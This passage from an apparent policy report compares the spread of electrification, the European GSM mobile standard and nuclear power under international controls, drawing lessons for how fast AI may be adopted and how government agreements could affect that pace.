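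Narayanan and Kapoor also think these stages feed back into one another. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers needed data from real roads to improve the cars, and they needed better cars before they could drive on more roads. If most uses of AI work like this, slow adoption will also slow invention.

The factory case is good evidence for one part of this argument, that adaptation can take decades after a product works, but it cannot show whether AI research will run short of ideas or data. The delay has also varied in length. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared steam, electricity and information technology, and found that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution to American growth before 1995. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, concludes in the International Monetary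 Fund's magazine that AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though it too will require broad reorganisation.

### Reasons AI might spread faster than electricity

#### Networks that already exist

Electricity needed power stations, lines and wiring. Many small manufacturers could not afford a power plant of their own and got electricity only when a utility reached them. An AI service can reach anyone with a computer and an internet connection, so places with good connections should avoid much of that wait.

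Larger American firms, however, did not have to wait for the network. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity. Many of these firms had electricity but still drove their machines in groups. Existing networks can therefore help a firm start using AI sooner, but the firm still has to reorganise its work afterwards.

#### Updates that reach every user

A software company can improve its product for all its customers at once, while a factory had to buy and install each new motor. Electricity had a partial equivalent when a utility replaced its steam engines with more efficient turbines, because every connected factory could then get cheaper current without changing anything. But the saving was small because energy was a small part of costs, and the larger gains still required a new factory layout.

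An AI update can do more than cheaper electricity could, since it may let an existing user automate a task that previously couldn't be automated. The new ability will spread quickly where it fits into the user's existing work. A hospital may still need to test the updated system, and a firm may need to decide who checks its output. Frequent updates could add to this work if each one changes how the system behaves.

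#### AI that does some of the reorganising

Second Thoughts raises a more fundamental objection, that a sufficiently capable system might adapt itself to a job. Sarma and colleagues describe the same argument as part of the case for rapid diffusion. Earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job around the machine, and an electric motor could not help them by studying the factory and drawing up a better floor plan.

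Some of the obstacles that David described would then shrink. The shortage of experienced architects and engineers lasted because each person had to learn the new methods, but a developer could copy an AI system with equivalent skills to every customer. Supplying expertise along with the technology has a small precedent in factory history. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because buying motors did not automatically make a factory more productive.

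An AI consultant might design a better hospital in an afternoon, but other obstacles would remain. The existing building would still have value, so its owner might be reluctant to replace it. The consultant would also need staff to explain routines that nobody had written down, and managers would have to accept a plan under which some of them might lose their jobs.

Competition could spread AI even where managers are reluctant to adopt it. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and firms willing to ignore rules could adopt AI early and outcompete the rest. In the invented factory example, the firm without an old plant chooses the new design. New companies that sell software or advice need less construction than a new factory, so they could displace established firms faster than electric factories displaced steam-powered ones. This would be less likely in sectors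 such as hospitals and power supply, which depend on licences and expensive equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that safety will and should limit the pace. They expect existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and fear of liability to restrain firms, and they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. The commercial reasons for restraint weaken as systems become more reliable, and the rest depend on what people decide to permit. Second Thoughts therefore describes the whole outlook as resting on a prediction that AI will not become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice to keep people in charge of it even when removing them would be profitable.

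The history of electrification cannot settle this disagreement, because no earlier general-purpose technology could help redesign the workplace. More direct evidence would be established firms reorganising faster, or firms built around AI from the start quickly gaining market share.

### What governments could change

The government decisions in David and Wright's account of America are domestic. Political changes let utilities largely escape regulation by towns and operate across whole regions, which helped them build larger networks and lower their prices. Congress restricted immigration, which kept labour scarce. The United States passed these immigration laws alone, although they affected people in many countries.

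Neither they nor Devine cites agreements between governments as a reason for the timing. Both studies were about factories and productivity, so this omission is only weak evidence that agreements were unimportant. But the technology did cross borders through commerce. As early as 1893, Siemens-Halske, a company of German origin, was bidding to electrify a textile mill in South Carolina. A treaty on electrical equipment could have made such sales cheaper, but most mill owners would still have had buildings that they had no reason to abandon.

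The same reasoning applies to AI if reorganising work is the main limit on adoption. Suppose firms in a country wait 3 years for access to a system and then take 20 years to reorganise. An agreement that halves the wait cuts the total from 23 years to 21.5, or by about 7%. If capable AI shortened the reorganisation to 4 years, the same agreement would cut the total from 7 years to 5.5, or by 21%. International agreements on access therefore matter more if AI speeds its own adoption, as critics of Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

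Governments have some influence over adaptation. For instance, firms may be waiting for clear liability rules. Narayanan recommends public investment in training, AI literacy, open data and energy infrastructure. A government can do most of this without a treaty.

Slow reorganisation limits how much governments can speed up the adoption of AI by agreement, but not how much they can slow it down. Firms cannot reorganise around a system they are not allowed to buy, so a strict and well-enforced limit could delay adoption even where reorganisation had previously determined its speed. Narayanan opposes policies to prevent the proliferation of AI, partly because he thinks they would make shocks more sudden when they came.

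## Mobile telephones and the common European standard

Someone who bought a mobile phone could use it the same day, whereas factory owners had to rebuild before they gained much from electric power. The main obstacles to adopting mobile phones were price, network coverage and whether anyone sold the service in that country, and governments had some influence over all three. In the 1980s European governments used that influence together by agreeing on a single digital system, GSM (originally Groupe Spécial Mobile, later Global System for Mobile Communications), which they hoped would spread quickly and work across borders.

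### How Europe agreed on GSM

The first cellular networks opened around 1980. They divided a territory into cells, each with its own antenna, and carried voices as analogue signals. The systems in the European Community were largely incompatible, so a phone from one country often did not work in the next. *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007) traces GSM to a 1982 proposal by Nordic and Dutch operators to CEPT, the conference of Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations. Operators from 13 countries then spent five years settling the objectives and basic technology of a common digital system.

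In 1987, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy agreed on a single European standard, with commercial service by 1991 (*Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*, Science Museum, London). That June, the Council of the European Communities required member states to reserve frequencies for GSM by 1 January 1991 (*Council Directive 87/372/EEC*, 1987). The reserved bands were 905–914 and 950–959 MHz, or equivalent parts of the wider bands at 890–915 and 935–960 MHz. Governments also had to prepare plans for GSM to take over all of the wider bands as demand grew, although some were already using parts of them for other services.

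The timetable for building networks was not binding. *Council Recommendation 87/371/EEC* (1987) called for operators to start service by 1991, cover major cities by 1993 and cover the main routes between them by 1995.

That September, 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding, according to *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), a statement by the industry's trade association, GSMA. They included operators from Finland, Norway and Sweden, which were outside the Community and not bound by its directive. The signatories promised to build their next networks to the common standard and to open them in 1991. In Ericsson's *All agreed*, a company history, Stephen Temple, the British official who led the work on the memorandum, explains that the promise to build gave manufacturers a market to plan for and the promised opening date gave the project momentum.

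The operators also coordinated their purchases. They signed ten contracts for network equipment in the autumn of 1988, according to *GSM UMTS milestones* (2007), a chronology from 3GPP, which now maintains the standard. In 1994 CEPT asked its members to commit to the GSM frequencies too, arguing in *ERC/DEC/(94)01* (1994) that manufacturers and operators needed this assurance before they would invest.

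The operators narrowly missed their launch date of 1 July 1991. Ericsson made demonstration calls in several countries that day, but Sweden's operator held off from launching, according to Ericsson's *Who was first*. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* dates the first commercial service to January 1992, in Finland, and counts 13 networks by the end of that year. GSM had 1 million users in 1993 and 10 million in 1995, by which time 100 networks in 60 countries were using it.

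Temple (2007), in *GSM MOU*, calls the memorandum pivotal but lists other causes of this growth. Governments licensed competing operators, usually two per country. Operators subsidised handsets and built networks that matched the coverage of the analogue ones. The German operator Mannesmann pushed manufacturers to supply phones because it had no alternative to GSM.

### The American alternative

The United States had started with the opposite policy. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required every cellular operator to use one analogue standard, AMPS. Phones were then expensive, and the FCC wanted customers to be able to use theirs in other cities and keep them when switching between the two operators in their area.

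The FCC did not choose a standard for the digital licences of the 1990s. Its stated aim in the Federal Register (1994) was to create a competitive market quickly, and operators introduced several incompatible digital systems. The FCC concluded in the Federal Register (2002) that operators had still managed to offer nationwide service. They bought licences in many areas, made agreements with other operators that used the same technology, and sold phones that could switch to AMPS where no compatible digital signal existed. Because the American digital market still relied on AMPS, a mandatory standard from the previous generation, it is an imperfect example of adoption without a mandatory standard.

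### Why a common standard could speed or slow adoption

A common standard creates a larger market, which can greatly lower prices. If a handset cost a hypothetical $50 million to develop, that would add $500 to the price of each phone if the maker sold 100,000, but only $5 if it sold 10 million. The Council expected phones to make up most of the system's cost and wanted them to become cheaper than existing phones once production passed 100,000. *GSM Goes to Market* (Sinclair, 2007) reports that early GSM prototypes cost $20,000, while the cheapest phones in 2007 cost less than $25.

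The common standard cannot explain all of that fall, because electronics were becoming cheaper anyway. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, note that a mobile phone cost about $3,000 in the early 1980s and could cost as little as $200 ten years later, when the world had seven analogue systems.

Roaming, the ability to use a phone on another operator's network while travelling, also made phones more useful. Temple considers it the feature that made GSM essential for business customers. A single standard also reduces the risk of buying a phone that soon becomes useless.

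But a standard can lock users into a poor choice. Gruber and Verboven cite Japan, where the government promoted an analogue system for high-definition television while the rest of the world moved towards digital. In mobile telephony, competition in the United States allowed a new technology, CDMA, to develop, and it became the basis of third-generation systems, including Europe's. If every country had required GSM from the start, CDMA might have taken longer to reach the market.

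Standards can also outlast their usefulness. By 2002 the FCC had found that the AMPS rule made operators run two networks and tied up frequencies that digital service could use more efficiently. It still kept the rule for another five years, partly because people with hearing aids lacked suitable digital phones. In Europe, the GSM band stayed closed to UMTS, the third-generation system, until a 2009 amendment to the Council of the European Communities' directive.

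### Estimates for analogue networks

Comparing Europe with the United States would not isolate the effect of a standard, because phone owners in the United States, Canada and, until 1999, Mexico also paid for the calls they received. Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, found signs that this practice slowed adoption. Economists have therefore compared larger groups of countries.

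Gruber and Verboven used subscriber figures for 140 countries from 1981 to 1997 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. They fitted the logistic curve and let its steepness, b, change when a country introduced competing operators or competing technical systems. Because most countries were at too early a stage for the ceiling to be estimated, Gruber and Verboven assumed one of 45% of the population and reported that other values gave similar results.

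The model can separate the effect of standards from that of competition because the two policies do not always go together. Two operators in a country may use the same system, and in five countries a monopoly ran more than one analogue system. The model also adjusts for income, the number of fixed telephone lines and the waiting list for them. The ranges in the table cover the model's four main versions.

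| | Analogue networks | Digital networks |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with one system | 105 | 79 |
| Countries with competing systems | 13 | 8 |
| Effect of competing systems on b | −0.046 to +0.002 | −0.198 to −0.009 |
| Effect of competing operators on b | +0.032 to +0.059 | +0.119 to +0.181 |

While adoption is far below its ceiling, a change of 0.01 in b changes the annual growth in users by about one percentage point. Gruber and Verboven also estimated more detailed versions of the model, in which competing analogue systems lowered b by 0.060 to 0.073. After five years, a country with competing systems would therefore have 26 to 31% fewer users than an otherwise identical country with a single system.

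They concluded that a single standard considerably accelerated the spread of analogue phones, but this result depends on an assumption about late starters. All the detailed versions, and three of the four main ones, assume that countries which begin late or at a low level eventually catch up completely. The remaining version allows initial differences to persist. An estimated 78% of those differences did persist, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the data clearly favour this version over full catching up. In this version, the effect of competing systems is +0.002, which is practically zero.

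The model also records only whether a country had one system or several, so a country that had designed its own system, incompatible with all its neighbours' systems, would count the same as one that shared a system with other countries. The estimate therefore provides little evidence about the effect of agreements between governments. Gruber and Verboven do observe that the analogue and digital systems adopted by the most countries came either from a large home market, as AMPS did, or from a group of countries with a common standard, as the Nordic system and GSM did.

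### Estimates for digital networks

For digital networks, a single standard more often meant GSM, so the comparison is more relevant to coordination. But only eight countries had competing digital systems by 1997, and all eight also had competing operators. The model therefore effectively compares them with the 40 countries where several operators shared one system.

Taken literally, the estimates mean that competing systems reduced a country's number of users after five years by 4 to 63%. The standard errors are so large that competing systems could instead have increased the number of users. Gruber and Verboven considered it too early to draw a reliable conclusion.

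Their evidence on competition between operators is stronger. Digital networks could carry three to six times as many calls as analogue ones on the same frequencies, so a new operator had room to attract customers. Its arrival clearly accelerated growth. When several digital operators started together, most of the gain came in the first year. Growth also rose in the year before a second operator entered a monopoly market, perhaps because the existing operator cut prices or advertised more to secure customers.

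Koski and Kretschmer examined when digital mobile service started, what it cost and how fast it spread. Their data ran up to 2000 and included call prices, which the earlier study lacked. They collected data on 32 industrialised countries and used 25 in their main estimates.

Countries that required a single standard started sooner. Calculated from the published coefficients, the rate at which countries launched service was between 4 and 27 times as high with a standard as without one, depending on the version of the model. This probably overstates the standard's own effect. Many of the countries that required GSM had operators that had promised to open networks in 1991. That promise may have mattered as much as the technical specification, but the model has no separate variable for it.

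The result for the speed of adoption is less secure because it depends on a statistical correction. Countries have adoption data only after service begins, and the ones that start early may be those where demand is strongest. Koski and Kretschmer corrected for this by estimating how likely each country was to have service and adding a term based on that estimate to the adoption model. The coefficient on a single standard is 11.8 (standard error 5.1) with the correction, but 0.4 (standard error 2.7) without it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

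Even the corrected coefficient is useful only for its direction. An effect of 11.8 would by itself raise the share of people with a digital phone from 0.01% to about 93%. The model also has a separate term for each country, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of a standard that a country never changes from the effects of the country's other permanent features.

Koski and Kretschmer also found higher call prices in countries with a single standard. They suggest that operators with incompatible systems cut prices more because customers who have bought a phone for one system are costly for a rival to win over. A single standard sped up adoption directly, but it also slowed adoption indirectly by raising prices. Competition between operators lowered prices but had no clear effect on adoption beyond that.

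Both studies treat government policy as given, so they may credit the standard with effects that came partly from governments' enthusiasm for mobile phones. They may also underestimate the standard's effect. If GSM made electronic components cheaper worldwide, countries with competing systems benefited too, and a comparison between countries would miss that gain.

### The spread to lower-income countries

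Mobile phones were rare in poorer countries when GSM began. In the ITU figures that Gruber and Verboven used, average adoption across 76 low- and lower-middle-income countries was below 0.05% of the population at the end of 1990, compared with 0.8% in 64 richer countries. Five years later the averages were 0.4% and 5.2%. Starting early had made little difference by itself, since the six poorer countries with ten full years of service averaged only 0.7%.

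By 2007, the GSMA counted more than 2.5 billion mobile users in 218 countries and territories, including 332 million at China Mobile alone. Technologies from the GSM family held 85% of the world market. These are the industry's own figures, published to mark the memorandum's anniversary, but they clearly show that mobile phones had spread far beyond rich countries.

Most of these countries were not part of the original agreement, but their operators could buy equipment that European commitments had helped bring to market, and many joined the memorandum later. Ericsson's *GSM changes everything* reports that 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the memorandum by the end of 1993. An agreement among a few large markets can therefore speed adoption elsewhere without a worldwide treaty.

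If the European standard helped mobile phones spread in poorer countries, it most likely did so by making handsets cheaper. The first large orders paid for much of the development, and by 2007 demand from China and India was increasing production further. But phones also became cheaper for reasons unrelated to the standard, and people could not use them until their government had licensed an operator and the operator had built a network.

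Domestic licensing better explains the differences between countries that could all buy the same phones. Gruber and Verboven found that mobile use grew faster where many people were waiting for a fixed line, a sign that the existing telephone company was failing to meet demand. A government could license a mobile operator to serve those people without consulting any other country. In the version of their model where initial differences persist, the effects of a late first licence lasted until about 2002.

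Prepaid billing, which does not require a common standard, removed another obstacle by letting people with irregular incomes buy calls in small amounts without a contract. Koski and Kretschmer counted only customers with monthly contracts, although the share of prepaid users was growing, and Gruber and Verboven's data end in 1997. Neither study can therefore show how much of the later growth came from prepaid billing and how much from GSM.

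Phones also spread further than the internet did. A basic GSM phone was mainly for calls and text messages. In 2007 GSMA counted more than 700 GSM operators in 218 countries and territories, but only about 120 mobile broadband networks, in 61 countries. Temple expected that five years later the cheapest GSM phone would cost a third as much as the cheapest third-generation phone, partly because the newer phones needed faster processors and a GSM chipset as well as their own. Most AI services need a data connection, so a forecast of their use based on the number of phone owners would count many people who could not yet use them.

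## Nuclear power under international promotion and control

Governments cooperated to spread nuclear power, as European governments did with GSM, but they also cooperated to control it, because some of the equipment and training needed for a power station can also help a country make a bomb. Nuclear power spread quickly for about thirty years and then stalled at roughly 30 countries. The controls were introduced while growth was slowing, but several other things changed in the same years.

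### What governments offered and withheld

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that governments share uranium and knowledge for peaceful use through a new international agency. Until then the United States had kept most nuclear technology secret, even from its allies. Under a programme named after the speech, Atoms for Peace, it signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied them with research reactors, fuel and training. The Soviet Union gave its own allies similar help.

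| Arrangement | What it offered | What it required or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace (1953) | Research reactors, fuel, training and declassified information | A promise of peaceful use, with inspections |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1957) | Technical help, training and safety standards | Inspection and accounting of nuclear material, known as safeguards |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and to exchange equipment and information | No weapons for states that had not tested one before 1967, and safeguards on all their nuclear material |
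| Nuclear Suppliers Group (guidelines published 1978) | Common conditions on which members would sell | Safeguards on listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants; from 1992, no reactors for most countries without safeguards on all their nuclear material |

The IAEA's statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, so faster adoption was an explicit aim. The agency never became the central fuel supplier Eisenhower had in mind, and countries kept buying reactors and fuel from one another.

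Promoting nuclear power helped create the proliferation problem that later controls addressed. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The members agreed on common export conditions so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. These guidelines are not a treaty, and each member decides on its own exports.

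The controls concentrate on two processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most reactor fuel. The same machines can enrich uranium to about 90%, which is suitable for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. A country can run power reactors without either process if it imports its fuel, so suppliers could sell reactors and withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants.

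### Rapid growth and a long plateau

Britain opened the first commercial nuclear power station in 1956. World capacity grew from less than 1 gigawatt (GW) in 1960 to about 100 GW in the late 1970s and 300 GW in the late 1980s. One large reactor produces about 1 GW. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) dates each country's first sizeable reactor, excluding small demonstration units. Most countries with nuclear power started building their first one between 1960 and 1980. From 1990 to 2010, only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first sizeable reactors to the grid.

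At the end of 2025 the world had 413 operating reactors with a total capacity of 377 GW, according to IAEA figures in Sky News Arabia's *هل تشعل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي سباق المفاعلات النووية؟*. They produced 8.4% of the world's electricity that year. Nuclear power's share peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual independent assessment that Green (2026) summarises in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. By the report's count, the number of reactors fell from a peak of 438 in 2002 to 411, in 31 countries, on 1 July 2026.

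Capacity figures vary with what the source counts. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the IAEA, gives 420 GW for the end of 2025. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) gives 423 GW of gross capacity, which includes the power that plants consume themselves. The status report leaves out 30 reactors in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan.

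The halving of nuclear power's share overstates its decline, because total electricity generation has grown much faster than nuclear output since the 1990s. Nuclear output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, but that record depended on China. Green notes that reactors outside China produced 14% less in 2025 than in 2006.

### Small national markets

A large reactor suits only some countries. Engineers usually avoid relying on one unit for more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because other plants must replace its output if it suddenly shuts down. By that rule, a 1 GW reactor needs a grid of at least about 10 GW. The reactor also costs billions before it earns anything, so the builder needs to be confident that there will be demand for its power a decade later.

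Brutschin and colleagues tested whether conditions like these explain which countries adopted nuclear power, and when. They studied 79 countries that had at some point expressed interest in nuclear power and had more than 1 GW of generating capacity in 2017. For each country and year from 1950 to 2018, they estimated the probability that the country would connect its first sizeable reactor to the grid that year.

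| Characteristic of the country | Estimated odds of introducing nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Electricity demand growing by more than 2 TWh a year | More than 10 times as high |
| Imports more than 25% of the fuel it uses for electricity | 3 times as high |
| Larger economy (by one standard deviation of log GDP) | 2 times as high |
| Foreign policy closer to that of the United States | About 1.5 times as high |
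| More liberalised electricity market | About half as high |

Multiplying the odds by ten can still leave the probability in any one year low. If a country with slow demand growth has a 0.5% chance of connecting its first reactor each year, an otherwise identical country with fast growth has a 4.8% chance. Over ten years, the chances are about 5% and 39%.

These results support a simple explanation for the stall. By the early 1990s, nearly all the rich countries and Soviet allies whose electricity demand had ever grown quickly already had nuclear power. The exceptions were Turkey, where political instability had halted several attempts, and fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway. Few other countries had both a reason to build a reactor and the means to do it.

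The demand measure partly reflects a country's size, since a large country passes the threshold of 2 TWh with much slower percentage growth than a small one. The model adjusts for GDP, but this may not completely separate demand from size. The model also covers only a country's first reactor, so it can explain why nuclear power stopped reaching new countries, but not why the United States stopped adding to its fleet. Weak demand probably contributed to the American slowdown too. After the oil shock of 1973, American electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and they had ordered more plants than they needed.

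### Accidents and safety rules

The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) changed public attitudes to nuclear power. Brutschin and colleagues found that the accidents had little effect on when countries introduced it. However, two earlier studies that they review found that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a statistically significant effect on construction. Another found no delays to plants but fewer new ones worldwide after Chernobyl.

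The 2021 model could easily miss an effect of accidents, because it counts an accident only in the year it happened and the two years after. A reactor usually connects to the grid many years after a government decides to build it, so if an accident led a government to drop its plans, the cancelled reactor would have connected long after those three years. Brutschin and colleagues also ran a version based on the start of construction, which shortens the delay but does not remove it.

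Accidents had clearer effects in countries that already had reactors. American utilities were still building about a third of what became the US fleet at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* describes a sharp rise in those plants' delays and costs. Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima and has not restarted many of them, and Germany closed its entire fleet. But American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years.

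Governments mostly decided on their own how to respond to accidents. France and South Korea kept building reactors after Three Mile Island in 1979, as did China after Fukushima in 2011. International conventions adopted after Chernobyl require countries to report accidents quickly and submit to peer review of their safety, but they leave licensing to national regulators. Safety rules may therefore have slowed nuclear power in several countries without governments coordinating to slow it.

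### Construction costs

Rising costs are a common explanation for the stall, but costs did not rise everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Costs rose steeply in the United States and much more slowly in many of the other countries, and they fell in some countries and periods. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

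South Korea is the clearest case of falling costs. *Not Dead Yet*, from the Breakthrough Institute, the organisation behind the study, describes costs in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India as fairly stable. Another summary of the same research, *Breakthrough’s Nuclear Cost Paper Most Downloaded of the Year at Energy Policy* (Kearney, 2016), says costs rose in France as well as the United States. Both descriptions could fit a mild increase in France, which can be called stable or rising depending on the comparison.

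The study measured overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it overnight and paid no interest. Suppose a builder borrows at 7% to construct a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spending equal instalments at the end of each year. Interest adds about 15% if construction takes five years and 38% if it takes ten, but the overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases.

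Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) made this objection in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They also accused the study of ignoring problems with the French data and objected to its use of early experimental and demonstration reactors. Starting a series with expensive prototypes can make later costs appear to fall. The criticism weakens the study's finding on long-run trends, but it does not show that the American experience was universal.

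High costs also result partly from slow construction. Building the same design repeatedly keeps a country's engineers and suppliers in practice. After a twenty-year break, they have to be trained again. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's short construction times to this kind of continuous programme. Zhangzhou 2, which China connected to the grid in 2025, took 62 months to build, compared with 163 months for India's Rajasthan 7. High costs are a good explanation for why American construction did not recover, but a weaker one for why nuclear power stopped reaching new countries around 1990.

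### Export controls on reactors

The American cancellations are also evidence that export controls were not the main cause of the slowdown. Controls could directly affect only countries that imported reactors or fuel. American utilities could buy reactors from American manufacturers without an export licence, and they had begun cancelling orders before the suppliers published their guidelines.

For those countries, Brutschin and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which found no correlation between ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear power plants. This is weak evidence that the treaty had no effect. Ratification brought both inspections and easier access to foreign technology, which could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Nearly every country eventually joined, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The 2021 study has no variable for the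 treaty or the suppliers' rules, so its support for the market explanation does not directly rule out an effect of controls.

Strict controls slowed India's nuclear power but did not stop it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lost access to most foreign reactors and fuel. It developed the Canadian reactor design on its own, building mostly small reactors of about 220 megawatts. In the 2000s, a uranium shortage forced it to run them below capacity.

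In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India that allowed members to sell to the country. In the next ten years no American or French company started building a reactor there, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Export controls had been an obstacle, but after the group removed them, liability and cost became the main obstacles.

Pakistan, also outside the treaty, bought a 300 MW reactor from China, which did not join the suppliers' group until 2004. Pakistan connected the reactor to the grid in 2000. Other suppliers' controls shifted this business to China, but Pakistan probably still got fewer reactors, and got them later, than it would have in an open market.

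#### How alliances affected supply

Alliances also influenced the choice of supplier in many other countries. Western companies sold mainly to rich countries and large economies, while the Soviet Union supplied its partners in COMECON, the Soviet-led economic bloc. In one version of the model Brutschin and colleagues used, membership of COMECON or the OECD more than quadrupled the odds of introducing nuclear power. They credit cooperation within the two blocs with bringing reactors to almost every suitable market between the 1960s and the 1980s.

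This is the best evidence that government cooperation sped up the adoption of nuclear power. Soviet help allowed some of eastern Europe's less advanced economies to adopt it early. But the membership variables also reflect wealth, industry and political stability, so they cannot isolate the effect of cooperation. Soviet plans for reactors in Cuba and Vietnam failed, while Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa and China introduced nuclear power without close ties to either superpower.

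Reactor supply has since shifted towards China and Russia. The IEA reports that 94% of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. In mid-2026, 22 reactors using Russian technology were under construction outside Russia, according to LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the status report. Western manufacturers lost their home orders, while Russia offered loans, fuel and construction in one package. The suppliers' group does not explain the shift, because both Russia and China are members.

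### Enrichment, reprocessing and weapons

The agreements had more effect on the equipment most useful for making weapons. In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States pressed for both sales to end, and neither country received a complete plant. Without one, South Korea still built one of the world's largest reactor fleets, using imported enriched fuel, and later exported reactors.

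Accepting controls on enrichment and reprocessing could even help a country obtain reactors. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It then chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors that used some American technology, and the first connected to the grid in August 2020. The suppliers might well have refused to provide the reactors without that commitment.

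But withholding equipment did not always stop a weapons programme. Pakistan made its first weapons material with centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. That difference does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy's warning was not an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, and American security guarantees also gave allies a reason not to build weapons.

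Iran's power reactor and its enrichment programme have had different histories. A German company began building the Bushehr power station in the 1970s and left after the 1979 revolution. Russia completed the plant, which was connected to the grid in 2011, and supplies its fuel, so it does not depend on Iranian enrichment. The enrichment programme led to years of sanctions, and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, as KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* recounts. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that his agency had carried out no on-site inspections in Iran for more than six months, apart from one at Bushehr in June, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

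The agreements therefore probably did little to slow nuclear electricity worldwide. They slowed it in a few countries outside the treaty, especially India, and led some buyers to turn to other suppliers. Their main effect was to make weapons-related equipment harder to get. Governments could target that equipment because most reactors can run on imported fuel, whereas the same AI chip can serve both civilian and military users. It is harder to tell how much of a slowdown coordination caused, because so many other things changed at once, and nuclear power is only one case.

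### The pledge to triple capacity

Governments began jointly promoting nuclear power again in December 2023, when more than 20 countries pledged at the COP28 climate conference to work towards tripling world nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. By September 2026, 38 countries had endorsed the goal, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry group.

Capacity has barely changed since the pledge. Zawya's *IAEA revises nuclear energy projections, foresees 2.5-fold capacity increase by 2050* reports that the IAEA counted 371.5 GW at the end of 2023, and the 377 GW at the end of 2025 was 1.5% more. But it is too early to judge the pledge by this change, because the 16 reactors that connected to the grid between 2023 and 2025 had taken an average of 10.9 years to build, so none could have resulted from it.

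Decisions to build are a better early measure. Quiggin (2026), an economist and critic of nuclear power, argues in *The state of nuclear power in 2026* that the pledge has produced only one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell C in Britain. His count leaves out South Korea, which signed the pledge and began building a reactor in 2025. But the South Korean government had revived that project before the pledge, and Britain had been planning Sizewell C for years, so even the one decision he credits to the pledge might have happened without it.

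The World Nuclear Association counts eleven construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. China was already expanding its fleet quickly before 2023. France, one of the countries that led the pledge, has not yet made a final investment decision on its six planned large reactors. Their estimated cost has risen to €72.8 billion, 41% above the 2021 estimate, and Infodujour's *Nucléaire* (2026) gives 2038 as the date for the first reactor.

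The pledge may have had more effect on finance. It called on the World Bank and similar lenders to support nuclear power, and in June 2025 the World Bank ended its long-standing refusal to do so. Its loans could help poorer countries that cannot borrow cheaply, but only once they have a regulator, a site and a suitable grid.

Governments have also set higher targets. If they met all of them, world capacity would reach 1,457 GW in 2050, more than triple the 2020 level. But 559 GW of this, or 38%, has no identified project behind it, up from 542 GW in the association's previous report. The association estimates that construction starts would have to rise to about six times their current rate by the mid-2030s. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) gives lower projections for 2050, with a high of 992 GW and a low of 561 GW. The low projection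 assumes that current trends and policies continue.

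## Genetically modified crops under conflicting national rules

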